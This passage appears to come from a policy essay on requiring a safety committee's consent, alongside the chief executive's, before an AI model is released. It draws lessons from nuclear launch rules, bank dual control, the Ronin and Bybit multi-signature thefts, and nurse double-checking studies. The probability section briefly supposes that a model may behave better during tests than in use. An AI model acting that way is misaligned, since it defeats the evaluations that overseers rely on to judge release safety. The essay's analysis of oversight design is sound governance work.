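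In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from "a sane president". The launch procedure gave him no way to know.

The Air Force took Hering out of training. He wasn't satisfied with the reply to his question and asked for other duties, but the Air Force began discharging him instead. It argued before a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order has no "need to know" whether the order is lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, as a human being and under his oath. The board recommended his discharge, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had attached conditions to his willingness to turn the keys. Hering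 denied this and said he had always been prepared to follow orders.

Hering's case shows how far the Air Force wanted to keep judgment out of the crew's job. The Air Force's reliability screening has the same aim. According to Wiese, it removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. From the military's point of view both are failures, since an enemy has to believe that a genuine order will produce a launch.

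### Betts and Waxman's proposal

More recent reformers have tried to put a check on the order itself. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* distinguishes earlier measures, which were meant to prevent an unauthorised launch, from current proposals to prevent an unwise first strike. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* divides the proposals into those that would have Congress approve the first use of nuclear weapons and those that would bring more executive branch officials into the launch process.

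Political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman made a proposal of the second kind in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. If the president ordered the first use of nuclear weapons, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal before the military could act. The president could still respond to a nuclear attack without these certifications.

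This would require three people to consent to a first strike instead of one. It would also slow the decision and force the president to explain it to at least two senior people. But neither official would certify that the strike was wise, and a genuine, lawful order can still be a terrible mistake.

One objection is that getting the certifications would take too long. The existing procedures favour speed over consultation because a president who believes that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond. Betts and Waxman largely avoid this problem by exempting retaliation. A harder case is a president who has intelligence that an enemy is about to launch. Striking first would require the certifications, but the president might think there was no time to get them. The rule would also need deputies who could certify if either official was out of reach.

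The other main objection is constitutional. The president is commander-in-chief, and critics argue that Congress can't give a subordinate the power to block a military order. Supporters can point to Congress's own powers to declare war and raise armies, although presidents have repeatedly sent forces into action without its approval. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, an essay that opposes limits, acknowledges that the Constitution deliberately divides authority over military matters. The requirement for a legal certificate is probably easier to defend than a veto over policy, because officers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

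This arrangement also has a practical weakness, because the president chooses both officials, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. A president determined to strike could replace an official who refused, though not instantly or in secret. Bruce Blair, who also wanted to add people to the chain of command, thought that "no single reform suffices", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

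Some people think an informal check already exists, but it relies on officers departing from the protocol they have trained to follow. Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use But Need More* considers a president who consults nobody and calls the command centre directly to order a strike. It calls it "inconceivable" that staff would simply authenticate the order and pass it on. That may be right, but Hering's discharge suggests that officers could be punished for departing from protocol.

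### What carries over to a release decision

The requirement that a second person be able to detect a wrong act applies almost unchanged to a safety committee, whose members need to be able to read a model's test results and notice that a test is missing, too easy or misleading. The Air Force requires this competence for the specific task, which suggests that a committee able to judge a model's hacking skills may still need outside help to judge its knowledge of biology. A company could also test its committee, for instance by giving members old evaluation reports with known faults and counting how many they find. The ban on pairing two interim-certified people is also worth copying. A newly appointed chief executive and a committee of new members should probably not approve a major release without someone more experienced.

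Thor's separate lines of command carry over to AI releases. A Minuteman deputy is junior to the commander, which does little harm when both have to follow the same genuine order. Being junior to the chief executive would do much more harm to a committee whose job is to disagree. The U.S. Air Force requires independence where it asks for judgment. An organisation that independently reviews the safety of a weapon system can't have direct responsibility for designing, producing or operating it. If the reviewers' independence is in doubt, the Air Force Safety Center must be told.

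A company can also make it physically difficult for one person to act alone. Its release system could require a separate credential from each key holder, with nobody able to see or reset both. Otherwise, the written rule would depend on an engineer's willingness to refuse if the chief executive said to launch a model before the committee had answered.

Authentication doesn't carry over to AI releases. Missile officers check whether a launch code matches, so if two of them disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they can look again. No comparable check shows whether an AI system is safe enough to release. A chief executive and a committee can both be competent, honest and fully informed, and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Missile officers also have a duty to turn their keys once they have authenticated the order, whereas a committee with a duty to consent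 would only be advising.

Certifying a weapon's design, which happens long before any crew takes charge of the weapon, is a closer nuclear counterpart to a release decision. The people responsible for a system submit a safety evaluation, and the Air Force Safety Center can request an independent one before deciding whether to certify the system. It can also remove certification later. The Department of Defense sets part of the standard in numbers. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals, the limit is one in a million. Engineers can test a switch or a barrier against these limits. AI companies have no comparable, generally accepted figure for a new model and no reliable way to calculate one, so a safety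 committee has to decide both how much risk to accept and whether the evidence shows that the model stays within that limit.

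## What bank dual control and multi-signature systems require

Bank employees who approve loans and payments need more judgment than a missile crew, because a loan officer cannot use a code to verify that a borrower will repay. Banks also make such decisions every day, under commercial pressure, so their supervisors know many of the ways a second approval can fail. Cryptocurrency companies guard large sums with multi-signature systems, in which software requires several approvals. Two of the largest thefts from such systems show the limits of enforcing approvals through software.

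### Joint custody, dual control and segregation of duties

US bank examiners look for joint custody, dual control and separation of duties, according to *Management and Internal Control Evaluation* (2025) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks. Bankers often mix up these three terms.

Joint custody means two people share responsibility for a physical object. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), an answer to a reader of a banking trade site, gives the example of a vault that opens only with a key and a combination. One employee has the key and another knows the combination, so neither can reach the cash alone. The protection disappears if the employee with the key learns the combination by watching the other dial it.

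Dual control includes approvals, where there may be nothing to lock up, although BankersOnline treats it as the same thing as joint custody. For a wire payment, for instance, one employee enters the amount and the recipient's account, and another compares them with the customer's instructions before releasing the money. *Internal Control* (2001), a booklet from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), recommends two signatures for every transaction above a set limit. The OCC supervises national banks in the United States and still lists the booklet in its handbook for examiners.

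Requiring two approvals only for payments above a limit saves time, but an employee can get around the rule by splitting a large payment into several small ones. An AI company that required joint consent only for releases above a certain number of users could get around its rule in much the same way, by adding users in batches.

Segregation of duties assigns the steps of a transaction to different people. With a loan, one employee might assess the borrower, another pay out the money and a third record the repayments. A separate loan review team later checks the quality of the bank's lending. The OCC's general principle is that nobody who authorises or records a transaction should also have custody of the asset. A loan officer who invented a borrower would need one colleague to pay out the money and another to overlook the missing repayments.

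Under dual control, two people check the same step before it happens, so they can prevent a loss. Segregation of duties often detects a problem later, when a false entry at one step does not match the records at another. In BankersOnline's example, one employee enters debits to an account and another, who cannot make entries, reconciles the balance.

A dual-key release rule is a form of dual control, but it depends on segregation of duties earlier in the process. If one team chooses the safety tests, runs them and summarises the results, both the chief executive and the committee rely on that team's honesty and skill. The OCC also recommends pre-numbered documents, which make a missing document easier to notice. A company could number each test run before it starts, so that a committee that received runs 1 to 40 without run 23 would know to ask for it.

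None of these controls works automatically. The OCC warns that well-trained people with good intentions can still become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused", and that written procedures are not enough if staff don't understand and follow them. Its examiners therefore rate a bank's controls as strong, satisfactory or weak in every supervisory cycle, and test them where they have doubts. FDIC examiners also consider whether the board limits management's ability to override the bank's procedures. Someone judging a release rule could likewise ask for records of past decisions and of any case in which management bypassed the committee.

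### Why banks make employees stay away

The OCC recommends that officers and employees in sensitive positions be absent for two consecutive weeks each year. FDIC examiners check for a policy that covers all officers and employees. The absence can be a holiday, a rotation to other duties or a combination of the two.

A two-week absence helps expose fraud because many frauds need constant attention. Suppose a clerk steals one customer's deposit and covers the gap with the next customer's money. The clerk must keep moving money between accounts and personally answer anyone who asks about a late payment. When the clerk is away for two weeks, a substitute opens the post, takes the calls and tries to balance the accounts, and is likely to find the gap.

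The FDIC calls mandatory absence policies highly effective against embezzlement, but says they lose most or all of their benefit if nobody takes over the absent person's work. If a clerk's work is left undone for two weeks, the clerk can resume hiding a theft on returning. A clerk who kept working from home could presumably keep hiding it too.

Compulsory absence would do little to prevent a single bad release, because a release takes one decision and no continuing effort to hide. It is better suited to the people who prepare the evidence. For example, the head of testing might leave weak results out of each report and be the only person who answers the committee's questions. If a deputy with full access to the earlier data ran the next evaluation while the head was away, the omissions would be harder to hide. The deputy might also find honest mistakes that the head had stopped noticing,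 such as a test that had become too easy for newer models.

### Two people at the head of a European bank

Most bank controls apply to employees well below the chief executive, but European law also has a rule for those who run the bank. Under Article 13 of Directive 2013/36/EU, authorities may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. They must refuse a licence if the members of its management body don't meet the directive's standards, which include good repute and enough knowledge, skill and experience. Earlier European banking law also required two people to direct a bank.

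This rule is the nearest banking parallel to sharing power at the head of an AI company. When two executives direct a bank, each knows the business well enough to question the other and to carry on if the other leaves. But Article 13 does not require both to sign every important decision. They may divide the work, with one running lending and the other finance, and each may have little say over the other's half. Both belong to management and share its interest in the bank's profits.

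Someone who directs a business may not be the right person to supervise it. In *Judgment of the General Court* (2018), regional banks of the French group Crédit Agricole challenged the European Central Bank's refusal to accept the chairs of their boards as people who effectively directed the banks. The EU General Court upheld the refusal. The second person directing each bank had to come from the executive side, and the chair had to remain free to oversee the executives.

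Applied to an AI company, the court's reasoning would rule out a safety committee chaired by an executive who also helps run the business.

FDIC examiners also assess the influence of any "dominant official", a person whose views prevail at the bank. They don't consider having one a problem in itself, but become concerned if the board lacks independence, the controls are weak or the strategy is risky. A European bank could likewise have two directing executives on paper while one made all the decisions.

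### Signing with m of n keys

Multi-signature authorization relies on digital signatures. Each signer has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. A computer combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for that exact message. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails.

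A multi-signature lock is a program with a list of n public keys. It carries out an instruction only after receiving valid signatures on that instruction from at least m of those keys. The signers can be in different countries and never meet, and their private keys can stay on their own devices.

The program checks only whether the signatures match the instruction, so it cannot detect whether the signers understood what they signed, whether someone forced them to sign, or whether one person had several of the keys.

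### Splitting one secret into shares

Secret sharing instead splits a single secret, such as the password to a safe, among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known scheme in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The scheme uses arithmetic with remainders. Pick a prime number larger than the secret, here 11, and after every calculation divide by 11 and keep only the remainder. Mathematicians call the numbers 0 to 10 with this arithmetic a prime field. Next, choose a random slope between 0 and 10, say 3, and draw the line that starts at the secret:

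f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

Each person receives one point on the line:

- Alice gets f(1) = 10.
- Ben gets f(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Carla gets f(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. If Alice and Ben combine their points, they subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which equals 3 in this arithmetic because −8 + 11 = 3, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from Alice's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Alice and Carla get the same answer. Their points are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6, so each step is again 3.

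Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. She knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10, so the secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. These are equally likely because the slope was random. With ordinary arithmetic and a positive slope, she would know that the secret was below 10, but using remainders removes that clue. Real systems use enormous primes so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every number.

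To require three shares instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a scheme that requires m shares uses a curve of degree m − 1.

Secret sharing is risky for repeated decisions because participants normally have to reassemble the secret to use it, and whoever controls the computer at that moment could keep a copy and act alone the next time. Whoever created the shares also knew the secret. Secret sharing works well for storing a backup key that people hope never to need. Multi-signature authorization requires new signatures for each instruction, so approval of one release would not carry over to the next. Some newer schemes let people who hold shares sign jointly without ever reassembling the key.

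### Stolen keys and lost keys

A thief needs m keys to misuse an m-of-n system. The system freezes once its owners have lost n − m + 1 keys, because fewer than m remain.

| System | Keys a thief must steal to misuse it | Keys the owners must lose to freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 2 |

Going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 adds protection against a lost key but makes theft somewhat easier, because a thief can steal any two of the three keys instead of needing one particular pair. A 3-of-5 system is better on both counts in the table, but it requires finding five trustworthy people and getting three of them to act each time.

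A dual-key release rule is a 2-of-2 system, so a refusal blocks a release just as a lost key does. The number in the last column is partly intended, because one refusal is supposed to stop a release. But releases would also stop if the committee's only signing device broke. A spare key for the committee solves this without weakening the chief executive's veto, as long as the software counts both of the committee's keys as one consent.

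The committee could also require three of its five members to sign for its consent, with the chief executive signing separately. A plain 4-of-6 system also takes four signatures, but it would let four committee members release a model without the chief executive.

The numbers in the table describe security only if each key is a separate obstacle. At Citibank, Ronin and Bybit, one mistake or one break-in got past several approvals at once.

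### Citibank: three approvers and one mistake

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, Courthouse News reported. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal of a loan not due for another three years. Revlon's finances were so poor that shares in the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

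*Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how this happened. Revlon was exchanging some lenders' loans for new ones and had decided to pay all the lenders their interest at the same time. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan, and to direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.

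Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which three people had to approve the transaction. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" (the team manager who had told the maker to start) reviewed it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. By default, the software sent payments out of the bank, and keeping the principal from going out required entries in three fields. The maker filled in only one, and all three people believed that this was enough.

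Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept about $500 million. In 2021, a federal judge sided with the lenders who kept the money, ruling that it would have been "irrational" for them to think the payment was an accident. The Second Circuit overturned this ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

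The third approval added almost no protection, because all three people had the same wrong idea of how the software worked. Someone who knew nothing about the three fields might have caught the error by asking how much money was about to leave the bank, since the amount was more than a hundred times the interest payment.

A release rule must therefore require **separate understanding**, meaning that the committee can reach its conclusion in a different way from the company. The committee could have outside experts repeat a few of the most important tests with their own tools, or it could write down how it expects a safe model to behave before reading the company's summary. If the company's testing team trains the committee's members to read its reports, the members will probably miss the same problems the team does.

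Outsiders may also trust a decision more because several people approved it. The judge in the 2021 Citibank case found it hard to believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks could send about $900 million by mistake. Customers and regulators might be slow to question a model that both a chief executive and a safety committee had cleared.

### Ronin: nine keys, but not nine owners

Ronin is a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) built for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, thieves stole about $620 million in digital currency from the bridge that moved players' money between Ronin and the Ethereum blockchain. They took 173,600 ether, which is Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

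Withdrawals from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators, a rule meant to prevent malicious transfers (Fortune, 2022). But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers broke into the company's systems after compromising one employee, which gave them all four signatures.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an online organisation linked to the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO for help with a surge of users, and the DAO had allowed the company to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, as Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) acknowledged. The attackers used it more than three months later. The system was meant to require thieves to steal five keys, but the attackers could obtain all five signatures through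 one company's systems.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it discovered the loss only after a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Separate keys can prevent a wrongful act, but someone still has to monitor for any that they fail to prevent. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

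Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network, and a higher threshold would have delayed withdrawals whenever too many were lagging. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine. A thief with the same five signatures would then have needed three more, but the loss of any two keys would have frozen the bridge.

Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause of the attack and planned to expand from nine to 21, and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if different people control them. If Sky Mavis had run 60 of 100 validators and withdrawals had required 51 signatures, one break-in at Sky Mavis could still have given the attacker enough keys to approve a withdrawal.

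A release rule likewise requires **separate control**. Its designer should count the people or organisations that can produce a signature, not the keys. These include an IT department that can reset the committee's password, and company lawyers who signed for the committee during a busy month and still have permission to do so. Any such delegation should expire on a fixed date unless the committee renews it.

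### Bybit: a genuine signature on a false transaction

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Within days, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The signers approved the transfer themselves, so the thieves, unlike the Ronin attackers, did not need the signers' private keys.

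Bybit was making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. Several people had to sign, including chief executive Ben Zhou, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. They prepared and viewed the transaction on a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, an outside provider of multi-signature software.

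The attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the code behind the page. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, explains that the page displayed an ordinary transfer but sent a different instruction to the signers' hardware devices. The signers approved it without checking the full details on their devices, and the attackers drained the wallet.

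The Bybit transaction passed the multi-signature check because enough people had signed and every signature matched the instruction. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same web page. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but this kind of attack can make a transaction look routine.

The accounts differ on where the fault lay. CSIS writes that the hackers exploited a vulnerability in the source code of the wallet's interface. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the Safe{Wallet} team said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in that code and that the attack came through the developer's machine. The team had an obvious interest in denying a flaw in its code, but Fierman's account also begins with the compromised machine. Either way, Bybit's signers relied on a page that neither they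 nor their employer controlled.

The signers don't deserve all the blame. Their hardware devices gave them a second view of the transaction, but this protects signers only if they can understand it in the time they have. Such devices have small screens and often show complex instructions as code that few people can read. The Safe{Wallet} team called the difficulty of verifying transactions a challenge for the whole industry and promised to work on it.

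Bybit could not reverse the transfer. When Communications of the ACM published its account, investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the total. Publishing a model's weights would be just as hard to undo.

A release rule must therefore also give the committee **its own way to check what it is approving**. The committee may read excellent test results for one version of a model while the company prepares to launch another with different weights or weaker safeguards. This could happen because of an attack or an engineer's late change. The committee's own technical staff can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and compare it with that of the version ready for launch. The fingerprint doesn't cover filters and other settings around the model, so the staff should also test the complete system that customers will use.

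## Calculating what a second consent prevents and costs

Requiring a second party's consent can stop a dangerous model that the first party would have released, but it can also stop a safe one. To judge whether the requirement is worthwhile, a designer has to estimate how often each will happen, how much harm the dangerous model would do, and how much benefit would be lost by blocking the safe one. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on whether the two parties make their mistakes independently and whether each still checks carefully when the other is checking too.

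People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects the total number of these errors. In a hierarchy, as the paper uses the term, a project goes ahead only if one level approves it and then a higher level does too. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project alone, so one may accept a project that another has rejected. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

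A dual-key rule works like a hierarchy, even though the committee does not rank above the chief executive. The AI industry is closer to a polyarchy, because several companies can each release a similar model.

### Dangerous models that get past both key holders

Call a model dangerous if a well-informed and impartial reviewer would refuse to release it. The chief executive wrongly passes such a model with probability a, and the committee with probability b. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the probability that both pass it is:

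ab

Engineers use the same multiplication when they install backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor, who studied redundancy in government, of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

In an invented example, the chief executive would pass 40% of dangerous models (a = 0.4) and the committee would pass 20% (b = 0.2). Both would pass only 8%.

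That figure is too optimistic, because both key holders usually read the same test results. A test may fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model may behave better during tests than in use. Let c be the probability that shared evidence misleads both key holders about a dangerous model. In the remaining cases, they judge independently, with the error rates a and b. The probability that both pass a dangerous model is now:

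c + (1 − c)ab

With c = 0.15, the chief executive alone passes 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 49% of dangerous models. Requiring both consents lowers this to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 21.8%. The second consent therefore prevents more than half of the dangerous releases, but misleading evidence accounts for more than two-thirds of those that remain.

Adding key holders does not correct the misleading evidence. A third one, as careful as the committee, would lower the figure from 21.8% to 16.4%, and no number of extra key holders could bring it below 15%. Halving c with the original two key holders would lower it to 14.9%. In this example, a company would do better to pay for separate tests than to add key holders who all read the same report.

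If misleading evidence fools both key holders, that is a common-cause (or common-mode) failure, like the one at Citibank, and its probability is hard to estimate. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, studied such failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that engineers generally had difficulty assessing their effect on safety systems with backups. The essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose separate hydraulic lines ran close enough together for one accident to cut them all.

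Even with good evidence, the key holders may wrongly pass the same models, because some dangers are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all dangerous models are easy to recognise, and the chief executive passes 10% of these and the committee 5%. Of the other half, the chief executive passes 70% and the committee 35%. Their average rates are still 40% and 20%, but 12.5% of dangerous models now get past both instead of 8%, because both make most of their mistakes on the hard cases. Including the cases where the evidence is misleading, the share that gets past both rises from 21.8% to 25.6%.

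If a company tested its committee on old reports with known faults, it could give the chief executive the same reports and count the faults that both missed. If the chief executive missed 40 faults out of 100 and the committee missed 20, they would both miss about 8 if their mistakes were independent. If they both missed 15, they would probably share a blind spot. The exercise can't measure c, because it covers only faults that someone has already found.

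### Safe models that the rule blocks

Let f be the probability that the chief executive wrongly blocks a safe model, and g the probability that the committee does. The model gets out only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, the rule blocks this share of safe models:

1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

Suppose the chief executive would block 5% of safe models (f = 0.05) and the committee would block 10% (g = 0.10). If their mistakes are independent, requiring the committee's consent as well raises the share of safe models blocked from 5% to 14.5%. If the chief executive objected only to models that the committee also blocked, the share would be 10%. Overlapping mistakes therefore reduce the number of safe models blocked, but they also make the rule worse at stopping dangerous ones.

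The table compares four ways of dividing the decision, using the same invented numbers.

| Whose consent the company needs | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 49% | 5% |
| Committee alone | 32% | 10% |
| Both, as under a dual-key rule | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| Either one, as in a polyarchy | 59.2% | 0.5% |

### When the second key is worth its cost

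Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 models are dangerous. The chief executive alone would release 490 of the dangerous models. Requiring the safety committee's consent as well would reduce that to 218, preventing 272 dangerous releases, but it would also raise the number of safe models blocked by 855, from 450 to 1,305.

Requiring the second consent is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 3.1 times (855 ÷ 272) as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe model, before counting the harm from delay.

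More generally, let p be the share of models that are dangerous, D the cost of releasing a dangerous model and B the cost of blocking a safe one. The second key is worth having if:

D / B > (1 − p)(1 − f)g / [p(1 − c)a(1 − b)]

The numerator of the fraction on the right is the share of models that are safe and that only the committee blocks. The denominator is the share of models that are dangerous and that the committee blocks after the chief executive approves them.

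The result is very sensitive to p. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the second consent is worthwhile only if a dangerous release is at least about 35 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. If one in a thousand is dangerous, the ratio rises to about 349. The second consent might not be worth the trouble for a minor update to a writing assistant, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic would easily meet even the higher threshold.

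Refusals are also often temporary, whereas a wrongful consent to publish a model's weights can't be undone. If the company can run another test, answer the committee's doubts and resubmit the model, a wrongful refusal costs it some weeks of sales.

Requiring a second consent also delays the 7,695 safe models that both key holders pass. If each delay does 2% as much harm as a wrongful block, the break-even ratio rises from 3.1 to 3.7. At 10%, the ratio is about 6. The members' time counts too. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), in which Sah and Stiglitz extend the analysis to committees, lists the hours that people spend on decisions as a drawback.

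The same method can test whether the chief executive's consent is worth requiring. Adding it to the committee's would prevent another 102 dangerous releases and block another 405 safe models, or about four safe models blocked for each dangerous release prevented. The chief executive's consent is less valuable than the committee's in this example because the committee is the better judge of danger. At a company whose committee knew little about AI, the chief executive's consent could be the more valuable of the two.

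### If each key holder relies on the other

So far, the example assumes that the chief executive and the committee each check as carefully as they would alone, but sharing the decision may make both less careful. The chief executive may skim a report because the committee will study it, while the committee assumes that nobody would propose a launch without having checked the basics. If each then passes 65% of the dangerous models that the evidence would have let them catch, together they pass 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 51%, of all dangerous models. That is slightly more than the 49% that the chief executive would have passed alone.

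Requiring both consents does worse than the chief executive originally did alone only if both parties relax a great deal. If the committee still passed only 20% of unsafe releases, the pair would pass 20% even if the chief executive stopped checking altogether. The committee's care matters most, because its own error rate would have to rise above 40% before the rule could do worse.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure. One reason was common-mode error, since each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers. Another was "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. Sagan noted, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, that people, unlike machine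 parts, know that they have a backup.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) sets out the numbers in a model Sagan used to illustrate shirking. One guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards would be completely ineffective. But a dual-key rule only goes from one checker to two, and in Sagan's model a second guard improves security. Two guards would each be 60% effective, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 84%. That chance starts to decline with the third guard, when it falls to 83%.

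Making both key holders in the release example 15 points worse raises a to 0.55 and b to 0.35. The pair would then pass about 31% of dangerous models, which is more than 21.8% but still much less than 49%.

Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, accepted Sagan's warning but objected that there were no public data on how strong the effect was. If each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, rather than by 15 points, the force would never become useless. Extra guards might even make each one more effective, because guards may run away from a fight they expect to lose. A safety committee might similarly work harder if it could stop a release than if it could only offer advice. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

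The paper *Redundancy and Reliability* shows when shirking would cancel the benefit of another checker. Each person checks until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. A second checker reduces that benefit, since an error gets through only if both people miss it. As people relax, further effort also becomes less burdensome. Two checkers are more reliable than one if a 1% rise in someone's chance of missing an error reduces the burden of further effort by more than 1%, and less reliable if it reduces the burden by less than 1%. At exactly 1%, two similar people who would each miss 40% of errors alone would each miss about 63% when paired, and together they would still miss 40%.

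The relaxed key holders in the invented example are just past this point, at 65%. But the theory assumes that people care only whether the final decision is right. A committee that must answer for whatever it missed, even if the chief executive missed it too, has less reason to relax.

Sagan's third hypothesis was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An AI company might cut its early safety work because the committee would catch problems later. In the invented example, if the share of models that were dangerous rose from 10% to about 22.5%, the company would release as many dangerous models as it did when only the chief executive had to consent.

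Sagan thought overcompensation helped explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first ring. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's maker, initially supported a postponement but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and both failed. Others give more weight to the pressure to launch, or to NASA's gradual acceptance of known problems, and these explanations don't exclude Sagan's.

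### What hospitals have found

Hospitals provide better data, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviews 13 studies of this practice, including three randomised trials. The table gives the trials and the review's best observational study comparing error rates.

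| Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on three Australian geriatric wards, 129,234 doses over 46 weeks | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers, 2.98 with one | Staff reported some kinds of error voluntarily |
| Trial in a US hospital, 5,238 insulin injections to 266 patients | No significant difference after allowing for repeated injections by the same nurse | Nurses reported their own errors in the two-checker group, while researchers read the records of the other |
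| Simulated patient in the US, 43 pairs of nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose under the two-checker rule, 9% under the one-checker rule | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Observation in a Finnish hospital, 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower with two checkers | Nobody assigned the checks at random |

On balance, these results suggest a benefit, but each has a flaw that could exaggerate it. In the simulation, most nurses missed the wrong dose even when the rules required two checkers. Koyama and colleagues found little compelling evidence that double-checking significantly reduces errors, and no study in their review measured harm to patients.

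The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that weak studies were no reason to give up the practice, and recommended using it judiciously. This is a fair point about rare disasters, which a trial of a few thousand doses would probably miss.

A larger observational study suggests why a second check may achieve so little. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The second nurse was supposed to check the dose independently, without hearing from the first what to expect.

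The nurses carried out 93% of the required double-checks, but almost always "primed" each other by sharing details such as the name of the drug. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. Westbrook and colleagues reported 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The required checks took about 133 hours of nurses' time each day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

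Double-checking looked more useful when it was optional. Nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to ask for a second check and 37 when they did not, a difference that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience, interruptions and other factors. Nurses may have asked for a second check when they had a particular doubt, which would give the second nurse something specific to look for. But the doses they chose to double-check may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

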